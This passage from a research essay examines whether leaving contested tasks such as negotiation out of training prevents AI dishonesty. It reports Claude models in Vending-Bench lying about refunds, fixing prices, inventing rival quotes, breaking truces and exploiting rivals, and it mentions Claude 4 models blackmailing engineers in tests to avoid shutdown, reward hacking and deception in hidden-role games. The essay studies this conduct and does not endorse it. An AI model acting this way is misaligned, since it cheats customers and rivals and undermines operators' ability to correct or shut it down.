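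Dubiński and colleagues measured the effect on a model's apparent identity. They trained GPT-4.1 on an earlier dataset of harmless personal answers, written in a distinctive format, that all matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as favourite composer. Without inoculation, the trained model said its name was Hitler in 31% of replies in that format. Of ten models trained with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character, seven did so in at most 1% of such replies.

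The closest test to a contested task is in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025). They trained a model on 24,000 persuasive and toxic replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's opinions. Four of the five inoculation prompts they tried, such as a request for a very mean and disrespectful response, made the trained model less abusive than training without an inoculation prompt did. Another model, acting as judge, also rated the models trained with those four prompts as slightly more persuasive. People wrote the replies, but the model learned by imitating them and was not rewarded for changing anyone's mind.

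There is also some evidence from reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's production training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the inoculated models scored about as well as models that had never learned to hack.

Inoculation does not stop a model from acquiring the skill. The inoculated models that Tan and colleagues trained on insecure code kept writing it after the instruction was removed, although they behaved well elsewhere. An instruction aimed at the narrow conduct can reduce that too, as Wichers and colleagues found with reward hacking, but the model can still behave that way. When Dubiński and colleagues restored the inoculation prompt, their models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time. The models also did so in a substantial share of replies when told never to adopt unexpected characters,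 apparently because the wording was similar to that of the inoculation prompt.

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with confident falsehoods, under an instruction to do so and to be truthful about everything else. When it trained on answers it had written itself, as a model does in reinforcement learning, it behaved well afterwards unless the researchers restored the exact instruction. With the instruction in place, 11.6% of its answers to questions unrelated to trivia were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when it had trained on another model's answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, they found no such benefit from training the model on its own answers.

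Tying the bad conduct to a made-up word doesn't reliably keep it out of ordinary use either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token that ordinary users would never type, but English synonyms for the token often still triggered the conduct.

The rules of some contested tasks already act as a kind of inoculation. Werewolf requires a wolf to hide its identity, much as the teacher's request explained the insecure code. But in their sales experiments, El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful while the reward sometimes favoured falsehood. A model that lies in the sales task is disobeying as well as deceiving, so the character account predicts more carry-over from that task than from Werewolf. A developer could inoculate the sales task by permitting lies, but the model would then lie more during training. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts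 that elicited the most bad conduct before training generally worked best. Permitting lies would also be hard to combine with a manipulation penalty, which would penalize those same lies.

### Training in reasons and character

If conduct carries over through a model's character, a developer might protect the model by first making that character firmly honest. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to do something similar after Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down.

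Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice, worked equally well even though it never showed an AI resisting temptation. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

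Kutasov and colleagues then tested whether such gains survive reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had first trained on documents about the constitution, and trained all four with reinforcement learning. The three kept their advantage throughout. However, the reinforcement learning tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, which supported the earlier training. A reward for getting a signature by any means would work against it. The researchers explicitly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it.

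*Shallow Beliefs* gives a reason for caution about that harder case. Researchers trained a model on documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with being a well-behaved assistant, hoping the belief would work like an inoculation prompt. The model kept the belief under hostile questioning and in debate, but hacking still made it misaligned. That belief is much narrower than the character described in Claude's constitution, so broader teaching might work better. But Anthropic says it has applied its methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which would include Opus 4.7, the model that business-skills training helped to make dishonest.

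## A developer that removed the training: Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in "business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". It dropped this training for the next model, Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. In the Opus 4.8 system card, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic explains that it did so because the training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty".

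Anthropic also describes a drawback. In a simulated business, Opus 4.8 didn't repeat Opus 4.7's misconduct, but it earned less because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. Anthropic says it is working on training to improve business ability while keeping the model's conduct ethical, so it apparently didn't intend to leave these skills out permanently.

The short passage doesn't describe the removed tasks, what their reward counted or whether a judge penalized lies. Anthropic may have removed tasks that rewarded only the outcome, or tasks with a penalty that had failed. The case shows what one developer did when it found a problem, but it doesn't compare exclusion with a penalty. Anthropic also removed two kinds of training at once, and the card doesn't separate their effects. Practice in making money might teach a model to lie, while practice against dishonest agents might mostly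 teach it to recognise lies.

### A simulated year in business

The simulated business is Vending-Bench 2, a test made by the company Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, order stock, fill the machine and set prices. Its score is the bank balance at the end. The published score is an average over five runs, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a reference page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

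*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the test, gives more of the rules. The business pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt after missing ten days of payments. Sales depend on the price, the season, the day of the week and the weather. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, so a model has to remember what it agreed with a supplier months earlier.

Version 2 of the test added suppliers that try to cheat the model and customers who complain and ask for refunds. A refund counts only as a loss in the score. Lying to a supplier about a rival's lower price isn't penalized and may bring a discount. The score works like an outcome-only reward, but Vending-Bench is a test, and Anthropic doesn't say that it trained any model on it.

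In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so a small price cut can take most of a rival's sales. All the sellers would earn more if they agreed to keep prices high. The models can also report each other for unfair behaviour. *Andon Labs*, a reference page on the company, quotes part of the instructions for an Arena test of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access Anthropic model, and describes them as threatening to shut down the less profitable agents.

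Misconduct on the test became a concern with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model says Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6 achieved the best result so far but also took worrying actions more often than earlier models. It colluded on prices, deceived other players, exploited one who was desperate, and falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them.

The card reproduces some of the model's private reasoning about a customer called Bonnie, whom it had promised a refund of $3.50. The model considered telling her that the payment had gone through, rejected this as dishonest, and then considered ignoring her. It then decided to pay, since answering more emails would take time worth more than $3.50, but changed its mind because "every dollar matters". It was right that emails would take time, because each action used up part of the simulated day. Although it rejected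 the lie as dishonest, most of its reasoning was about which option was cheapest.

The instructions may have encouraged this by telling the model that it would be "judged solely on your bank account balance" and should "do what it takes to maximize profits". Anthropic called this unusually direct and said it wasn't certain what part the wording had played. It advised developers to be more careful with such instructions when using Opus 4.6 than with earlier models.

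The customers in this game are asking for money they are owed, so lying to them is different from bluffing in poker, even if one could argue that a model told to maximize a balance is only playing the game. A shop owner who tells a manager to do what it takes doesn't usually mean that the manager may lie about refunds.

### Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (28 May 2026) summarises the misconduct of the three models it had warned about. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used control over a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices. In Opus 4.8, Andon Labs found only the price-fixing, and less of it.

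When one rival proposed coordinating prices, Opus 4.8 considered whether this was collusion that someone might report. It concluded that the simulation allowed this, accepted the proposal, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also often threatened price wars against agents that cut their prices, and told one that the rival would run out of money first.

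Price-fixing is hard to classify under the definitions in this debate. The sellers in a cartel don't deceive each other, and customers can see the price they pay, so the agreement harms customers without necessarily manipulating anyone. A penalty for manipulation might not apply to it. The threats are closer to manipulation, since they put pressure on the other seller.

Opus 4.8 did much worse at running a business. Anthropic reports the final balances for two settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model writes to itself before acting.

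| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 got.

Profit in this business depends heavily on supplier prices. In an Arena game from July 2026, the models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle and discussed selling them for $2.15, a margin of 65 cents. A seller who could buy the same bottle for 75 cents would make $1.40, more than twice as much.

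In the Arena, Opus 4.8 lost to both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It charged much more for a Coke than its competitors did and kept the price there after sales stopped, describing this in its reasoning as "premium positioning".

### How much the removal explains

Anthropic attributes both the better conduct and the lower earnings to the removal. It can judge this better than anyone else, because it knows what it removed and can examine how the training affected the model. The explanation has some credibility because Anthropic is admitting a problem with Opus 4.7, although it also gives the company a flattering reason for a bad score. But the passage doesn't say how Anthropic traced the dishonesty to this training. The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the business tasks, and Anthropic doesn't report doing so.

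Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 aren't such a pair, because they differ in other ways too. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows in sales, finance and other departments, Opus 4.8 completed 15.5% of tasks and Opus 4.7 completed 9.9%. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 4.8 was also the best at rejecting false premises in users' questions, and it gave the fewest wrong answers on four tests of factual knowledge, mainly because it more often declined to answer when unsure. Whatever produced these gains in honesty may also have helped to stop the lying in Vending-Bench. Removing the business training could itself have produced some of these gains, if the dishonesty had carried over to ordinary use, but Anthropic doesn't claim this in the card.

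The AutomationBench result supports part of Anthropic's account. A general decline in ability would probably have lowered that score too. A model that gets better at office work and worse at haggling with suppliers seems to have lost a specific kind of practice. However, Opus 4.8 also did badly on Blueprint-Bench 2, another Andon Labs test, and that result is hard to connect to business training.

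Reasoning effort accounts for much of the lost income. Opus 4.8 finished with 73% of Opus 4.7's balance at High effort but 27% at Max, because more reasoning improved Opus 4.7's results and worsened Opus 4.8's.

As an explanation, Andon Labs suggests that Opus 4.8 may have lost track of what it had learned about its suppliers. A simulated year produces more text than a model can process at once, so the program sometimes has to compact the text by replacing older parts with a shorter version. At Max, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as it did at High, or as Opus 4.7 did at Max, and the program had to compact its text more than twice as often. This is a hypothesis, but it fits some of the other failures. Opus 4.8 rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, including two called "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN".

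It also often left its machine mostly empty. Keeping a machine stocked doesn't require bargaining or resisting fraud, so a lack of practice against other agents is an unlikely cause. The fall in the final balance therefore probably overstates how much removing the training hurt performance. The supplier prices and the scams are better evidence, because the removed training was supposed to teach bargaining and resistance to fraud.

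Even these figures come from few runs. The $9,000 membership fee came from a single run, and one payment of that size could account for much of the thirtyfold difference. Anthropic gives the balances without error ranges. The absence of lies is also weaker evidence in a small sample, because a model that lied about a refund once in ten simulated years could easily go five without doing so. But each run contains thousands of decisions, and Andon Labs had found such conduct in all three Claude models it had warned about.

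Before Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 had already lied to suppliers and customers. The Opus 4.8 card mentions business training as an example, and only for Opus 4.7, so Opus 4.6 may or may not have had similar training. If it didn't, something else can produce the same misconduct, and removing the business tasks might not be enough to prevent it.

### Awareness of the simulation

Opus 4.8 often recognised that the vending business wasn't real, which could make its conduct worse or better. Andon Labs points out that a model can justify misconduct if it believes its actions affect no real people. But Opus 4.8 also sometimes considered what punishment the designers might have programmed into the simulation, which would be a reason to behave well.

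Other tests confirm that Opus 4.8 is good at telling tests from real use. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave it real deployment data and synthetic copies of the same tasks, and it told them apart with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 also easily recognised most of the simulated conversations in the company's own audits. It called this concerning because those audits are its best tool for predicting behaviour in many high-stakes settings.

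If recognising a simulation mainly gave the model an excuse to misbehave, Opus 4.8 should have misbehaved more than Opus 4.7. It misbehaved less, so this kind of awareness can't explain the improvement. If recognition mainly made the model cautious, some of the improvement might disappear in a real shop. Anthropic has some evidence against this, because the model's behaviour changed only modestly when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. But that result comes from Anthropic's own alignment tests, where the model isn't told to maximize a bank balance for a year.

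### Why Opus 4.8 declined to cheat

Andon Labs also thought the reasons Opus 4.8 gave for turning down unethical actions had more to do with fear of bad consequences than with ethics. For example, the model rejected one offer to fix prices as "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had refused to collude, saying "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains".

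A developer that leaves out the business tasks removes a reward for lying, but doesn't give the model a reason to be honest. A model that refuses to cheat only because it might be caught could start cheating once it becomes more confident that nobody will notice.

The published evidence for this reading is a few excerpts. A model may mention the rules out of respect as much as fear, and its written reasoning may not reflect its motives. Fear of consequences also can't easily explain why Andon Labs found no case of Opus 4.8 inventing a lower quote from another distributor. Suppliers have almost no way to check such a claim, so the lie carries little risk. A simpler explanation is that Opus 4.8 had not learned to use that tactic, which would fit Anthropic's account of the removal.

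### The later models

Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and on the same day Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described it as a partial step back towards the earlier models. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices.

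In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models had the same tendency to collude, a gap at least this wide would still appear by chance about one time in ten, so these runs alone are only moderate evidence of a difference. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of its emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's, so the extra emails don't fully explain the extra collusion.

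Fable 5 was unusually explicit about what it was doing. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a pricing agreement, which it thought could pass as "market stabilization". On another occasion it reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were part of the simulation. These justifications resemble those of the models that Williams and colleagues trained on user approval.

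Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect an action than on how much harm it would do, because soft deception and unspoken collusion are harder to spot than fraud. It warns against reading too much into one evaluation. Alternatively, the model could have learned this distinction from human attitudes, since many texts condemn insurance fraud as a crime, while exaggerating a rival's offer is common in haggling and many people tolerate it.

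By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, reports that the model's alignment was roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 in the company's own tests.

The same disagreement arose over Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit, in which another model tries to draw out bad behaviour in simulated conversations. Within a week, Andon Labs reported extensive misconduct by Opus 5 in an Arena with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

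According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It noticed that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed setting minimum prices or dividing products between sellers. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. In six Arena runs, it refunded its customers a total of $8.54, or about $1.42 per simulated year.

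TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, adds some details. After breaking an agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 didn't tell it for a week, during which both rivals undercut Kimi K3's prices. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being asked to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Andon Labs had seen Opus 4.6 lie by promising refunds that it never sent, but Opus 5 ignored the complaints instead.

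A judge that counts only false statements would rate that change as an improvement, even though the customer loses the same amount of money whether the seller lies in response to a complaint or never answers it.

The table below compares the conduct Andon Labs reported with results in the single-player test. For each of the two Opus 4 models, it shows the better of the balances at High and Max effort.

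| Model | Deception | Price-fixing | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Lied about refunds | Yes | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | None found | Yes, but less often | $5,787 |
| Fable 5 | Invented a rival quote | Yes, and proposed it | Below Opus 4.7 |
| Opus 5 | Invented rival quotes | Yes, and broke truces | $11,182 |

Anthropic's audits and Andon Labs' simulations may disagree because the audits cover many kinds of conversation, few of which are likely to involve a year of competition for money. A model may be honest in most settings and still cheat in this one, much as the models with conditional misalignment behaved well until a question resembled their training data. Both assessments could then be accurate, but a company that wants a model to run its purchasing should give more weight to the simulations.

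Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs rejects the idea that misconduct in a simulation is harmless because the model knows it isn't real. He argues that people can reliably tell a video game from real life, but nobody has shown that AI models can do the same. The UK institute's finding that Opus 4.8 was 79% accurate supports him, because a model that is wrong about one time in five will sometimes treat a real customer as a simulated one.

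### Whether misconduct was needed to make money

Models that cheated did not always do better. Among the three Opus models in the table, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lied and did well, while Opus 4.8 was more honest and did badly. But Fable 5 lied and colluded, and it still earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort. In the Arena it finished behind Opus 4.8 and also behind GPT-5.5, which had refused every offer to fix prices.

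The Opus 5 results complicate it further. Opus 5 averaged a record $11,182 in the single-player test, about 2% above Opus 4.7's best balance. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) mistakenly presents this figure as the result of the competition between the three models. GPT-5.6 Sol won the Arena, even though by Andon Labs' count it paid $655 in refunds, more than 75 times as much as Opus 5.

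A model therefore didn't need to ignore customers to win, and doing so saved Opus 5 very little. The difference in refunds was about $108 a year over six simulated years. The gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at High effort was about twenty times as large. Supplier prices, stock and fraud affect the balance far more than refunds do.

Sol didn't win honestly, though. Reece (2026), a software developer, quotes TechCrunch's account of one of Sol's schemes. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, promising that they would all sell out within days at a profit. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Customers almost always chose the cheapest drink, so by giving up one cent per bottle, Sol would probably take most of the sales.

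Sol either lied by proposing an agreement it never intended to keep, or changed its mind later and broke a promise. Breaking the agreement may have helped it win, and the published results don't separate what Sol earned this way from what it earned by good management. They show that a model can win while treating its customers fairly, but not that it can win while also treating its rivals fairly.

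GPT-5.5 is a better example on that point, since it beat Fable 5 while refusing to collude. But another company trained it differently, so its success doesn't show Anthropic how to produce a Claude model that bargains well without lying.

Models also have plenty of room to improve by legitimate means. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* gives a human baseline of $63,000 and attributes the models' lower scores to lapses in negotiating, checking suppliers and keeping to a strategy. Opus 5's record is less than a fifth of that baseline. A model could presumably make far more money by buying at good prices and avoiding swindlers than by withholding refunds of $3.50.

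### Whether the training returned

Anthropic said in May it was working on a replacement for the business training. The misconduct of Fable 5 in June and Opus 5 in July raises the question of whether Anthropic used the replacement, or the old training, on those models.

The general descriptions of training in the Fable 5 and Opus 5 system cards don't establish whether those models received the business training. The Fable 5 card describes a mixture of public internet data, other datasets and text generated by models, followed by further training meant to align the model's behaviour with Claude's constitution, and the Opus 5 card's description is almost the same. Neither mentions business skills or negotiation, but this is weak evidence that the business training was absent, because neither lists individual training tasks of any kind. Anthropic mentioned Opus 4.7's business training in the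 next model's card, while explaining an outside test result. The cards for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each have sections on Vending-Bench and on Andon Labs' testing, but the Opus 5 card has neither.

The models' conduct can't settle the question either. Fable 5 might have invented a supplier's quote because new business training rewarded it for low prices. It might also have learned from other tasks that only results count, or have been responding to an instruction to maximize its balance. Honesty can also change for reasons unrelated to business. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, a later model, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows are false. A model could come to obey such instructions without any practice in selling.

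The answer would change how to interpret the later results. If Anthropic brought business training back with a penalty for dishonesty, the invented quotes would be evidence that the penalty didn't work well enough. If Anthropic kept the training out, they would be evidence that a model can learn to lie in business without business training, and that leaving the training out protects less than the comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 suggests.

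## Which skills exclusion gives up and which it leaves in place

Practice at contested tasks can make a model better at bargaining, at noticing when someone is cheating it and at manipulating people. A developer that leaves these tasks out hopes to remove only the skill at manipulation. But Claude Opus 4.8 overpaid suppliers and fell for scams after Anthropic dropped its business training, which suggests that the useful skills can be lost too. Models also learn from text and from uncontested tasks such as mathematics, so a model may keep part of each skill, including manipulation, without that practice.

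### Bargaining and reasoning

Exclusion would give up more if games of bargaining and bluffing also taught a model general reasoning skills. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *SPIRAL* by training language models on three simple games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game. In Kuhn poker, two players each get one of three cards, and a player with a bad card can bluff by betting. In the negotiation game, two players trade goods, such as wheat and wood, that they value differently. One model played both sides of every game, earning 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss.

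The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no chatbot training. Its average on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the games contained no problems like those in the tests. Models with more prior training gained less. For example, the average for a small model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1 rose only from 60.4% to 61.8%.

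Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen on each game separately. The table shows its average score on the reasoning tests and its win rates against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in two games. Qwen never trained on Truth and Deception. In that game, one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions.

| Training | Reasoning tests | Negotiation game | Truth and Deception |
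|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 15.6% | 49.6% |
| Tic-tac-toe only | 41.3% | 30.5% | 79.9% |
| Poker only | 43.4% | 28.7% | 81.6% |
| Negotiation only | 40.0% | 39.1% | 82.8% |
| All three games | 44.5% | 33.2% | 84.0% |

Tic-tac-toe has no hidden information and no conversation, so a developer that excluded contested tasks could still use it. Alone, it produced 7.3 of the 10.5 points gained on the reasoning tests, while the negotiation game produced the smallest gain of the three. Training on ordinary mathematics problems raised the average to 46.0%, more than all the games together, and playing the games afterwards raised it to 47.9%. On these figures, a developer that already trains on mathematics would lose at most about two points on the reasoning tests by excluding poker and negotiation, and tic-tac-toe might recover some of those.

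Bargaining is harder to replace. Training on tic-tac-toe nearly doubled the win rate in the negotiation game, but much of that gain probably came from learning to take part in a game at all, since the average game lasted fewer than two moves before training and more than nine by the end. When Liu and colleagues had the single-game models play each other, the one trained on negotiation won 62.7% of its negotiation games, so it had learned something about trading that the models trained on other games had not. The buyer trained on Amazon products made large gains, which are stronger evidence that practice matters.

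Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) had less success with the method in *STRATAGEM*. When they reran it with the official code, the trained model scored 45% on AMC-23, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, compared with 50% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same problems.

The rerun doesn't refute the original result. AMC-23 has only 40 problems, so the drop amounts to two problems, whereas Liu and colleagues averaged their results over 32 attempts at each problem. Feng and colleagues report about 30 hours of processor time for a training run, while the original runs took about 200 hours on faster chips. Feng and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, so they had less reason to look hard for settings that suit the old one.

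Their explanation of the problem is still plausible. A reward for winning reinforces any reasoning that led to a win, whether a rule of thumb about kings and queens or a calculation of expected value, but only the calculation is useful in mathematics. Feng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 rate how general the reasoning was, and used the rating to scale how strongly each game changed the model. With the same three games, their version reached 60% on AMC-23. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) mentions another system, MARSHAL, whose training on games also helped with other tasks, but warns that such training can produce brittle skills.

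A model might also learn to hold a position without training on contested tasks. A developer could reward it for keeping a correct answer when a simulated user insists that the answer is wrong. The score would depend on whether the final answer is correct, which a program can check, and not on whether the model persuades the user. This would teach the model to resist pressure over facts, but not when to end negotiations with a supplier.

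### Manipulation without practice

Judging by the last column of the table, exclusion may not keep a model from becoming a capable deceiver. The model trained only on tic-tac-toe won 79.9% of its games of Truth and Deception, and the model trained on negotiation won 82.8%, so practice in bargaining added little. These figures combine the deceiver's and questioner's roles, and some of the gain again comes from learning to follow the rules.

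Larger models deceive in games without any known special training. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, had eight models play a game in which each player chooses A or B. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The model chose first, in secret, and then sent the other player a message. Its instructions did not mention lying, and the researchers counted deception only when the model announced one choice after making the other.

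The models deceived the other player in 217 of 1,152 games, or 19%. The rate varied from zero for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 49% for Llama 3 70B. Some of these cases could have been mistakes, but random errors wouldn't depend on whether a lie was useful. The researchers therefore changed the order of play so that the other player had already chosen when the message arrived and a lie could achieve nothing. Deception fell to 50 games in 1,152. When all the rewards were zero, it fell to 64.

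These are old models, and any language model's training text contains a great deal about such games. Still, most of the models in the experiment sometimes lied to win without being told to, so rewarding them for winning could strengthen that behaviour.

Hidden-role games give models more room to invent their own deceptions. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version of the game *Among Us* with five crewmates and two impostors, gave the players the rules without examples or suggested tactics, and ran 2,054 games with 18 models. Impostors invented cover stories, and some told the truth for a while to gain trust. Crewmates almost never lied, whereas the crewmates that Sarkar and colleagues trained often made up evidence against the real impostor. The two studies used different models and versions of the game, but the contrast fits the idea that rewards can make lying common in a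 role that doesn't require it.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used Elo, the chess rating system, to rate each model as impostor and as crewmate. Models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much better than the others as impostors but about equal to them as crewmates. The ratings are based on wins, so they also reflect how well a model moves around the map and chooses its victims. A crewmate also wins or loses together with four others, which makes it harder for a good detective to stand out.

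When a game assigns a player the role of impostor, deception is part of the role, and published strategy guides explain how to play it. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new game designed to avoid both problems. Five players carry out missions together, and before each mission every player secretly decides whether to cooperate or to sabotage it. The same rules apply in ten settings, including a hospital where saboteurs covertly favour certain patients and an insurer where they deny claims for profit. Saboteurs have a higher expected score than cooperators, to make up for the risk of discovery.

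All 12 models chose sabotage at least sometimes, but averaged over the settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 20%. Claude sabotaged about a quarter of missions in the fantasy setting and none in the hospital, so it seems to have treated sabotage as more acceptable in an obvious game. When saboteurs misled the others in discussion, they rarely stated outright falsehoods. They mostly steered the conversation or accused someone else, according to GPT-4o's classification of the messages.

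Nobody outside the companies knows whether the commercial models in these studies were trained on negotiation or similar games. Probably not all of them were, and the behaviour also appears in small open models and in models released before such training became common.

Current models are also highly persuasive, and they don't need tricks to persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared general-purpose models with several groups of people in text conversations about British policy. They did not train the models for the task, and just instructed them to rely on information. The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research. The debaters raised agreement with their assigned position by 8.3 percentage points,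 and the models raised it by 4.6 points more than that.

In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on another subject, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The models wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted a model to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The models' effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a second survey five to ten months later. In the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any effect when people made a new giving decision about four and a half months later.

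Exclusion can't remove a persuasive advantage that comes from writing many relevant claims quickly, because a model needs the same ability to answer ordinary questions. Listeners also do little to keep such a model honest. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. Whether a persuasive model tells the truth therefore depends mostly on its own tendency to do so.

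Exclusion can still protect that inclination. The model doesn't get the practice that would make its lies more effective or the reward that would make them more frequent, but it still knows how to lie. Even if it has never been rewarded for hiding a faulty gearbox, it can work out that hiding one would help.

### Training only the defender

A developer might keep the defensive skills by training the model only as the potential victim. In the car example, a separate model that doesn't change during training plays the seller, hiding the fault in some conversations and admitting it in others. The trained model plays the buyer and earns a point for correctly deciding whether the seller was honest, but never for misleading anyone.

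The honest sellers are essential because, if every seller lied, a buyer could get a perfect score by distrusting everyone and would never learn to tell honest sellers from dishonest ones. If half of them lie, and the buyer gets 1 point for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, distrusting everyone averages zero, as does trusting everyone. The buyer can then score higher only by telling the two kinds of seller apart. Without this balance, the developer could end up with a purchasing assistant that avoids scams by rejecting good suppliers along with bad ones.

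The reward also has to depend only on the buyer's own verdict. If it counted the price paid, it would again favour bluffs like the Amazon buyer's. If it counted whether other players agreed with the verdict, it could teach the model to invent evidence, as happened with Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates. Under these restrictions the task is no longer contested, because the score doesn't depend on what the other party believes or chooses. The model therefore learns to recognise a bad deal but not to negotiate a better one.

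Some evidence suggests that defensive skill needs its own training. In Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's games, models trained to reason better were much better at deception but hardly better at detecting it. The hidden-role player that He and colleagues trained became better at finding the hidden player, even against an unfamiliar opponent. This is promising, but the player had practised both sides of the game.

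The plan's weakness is that the seller never changes. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen at poker against fixed opponents instead of against itself. Its win rate against one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from zero to 62.5%, but its average on the reasoning tests was 33.4%, slightly below the untrained model's. Qwen had apparently learned to beat that opponent and little else. A buyer trained against one dishonest seller could similarly learn that seller's usual phrases and miss the same trick in different words.

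Using many different sellers would help, and so would replacing them with stronger ones from time to time. The most demanding training would come from a seller that learns from every failed deception, but then the developer would be training a manipulator. The developer could keep that model separate and never release it, so that the released model would still not be rewarded for lying. But it would still have built the kind of system that exclusion was supposed to avoid, and would have to prevent it from being stolen or misused.

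In some settings, there are other ways to detect deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Microsoft's Phi-4 while it answered questions under instructions to be honest or dishonest. In the Among Us games, the classifier ranked a deceptive statement above an honest one more than 95% of the time. Such a classifier could help a developer monitor its own model, but a purchasing assistant can't look inside a supplier's model and has to judge from the emails.

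### Whether learning to spot a lie teaches lying

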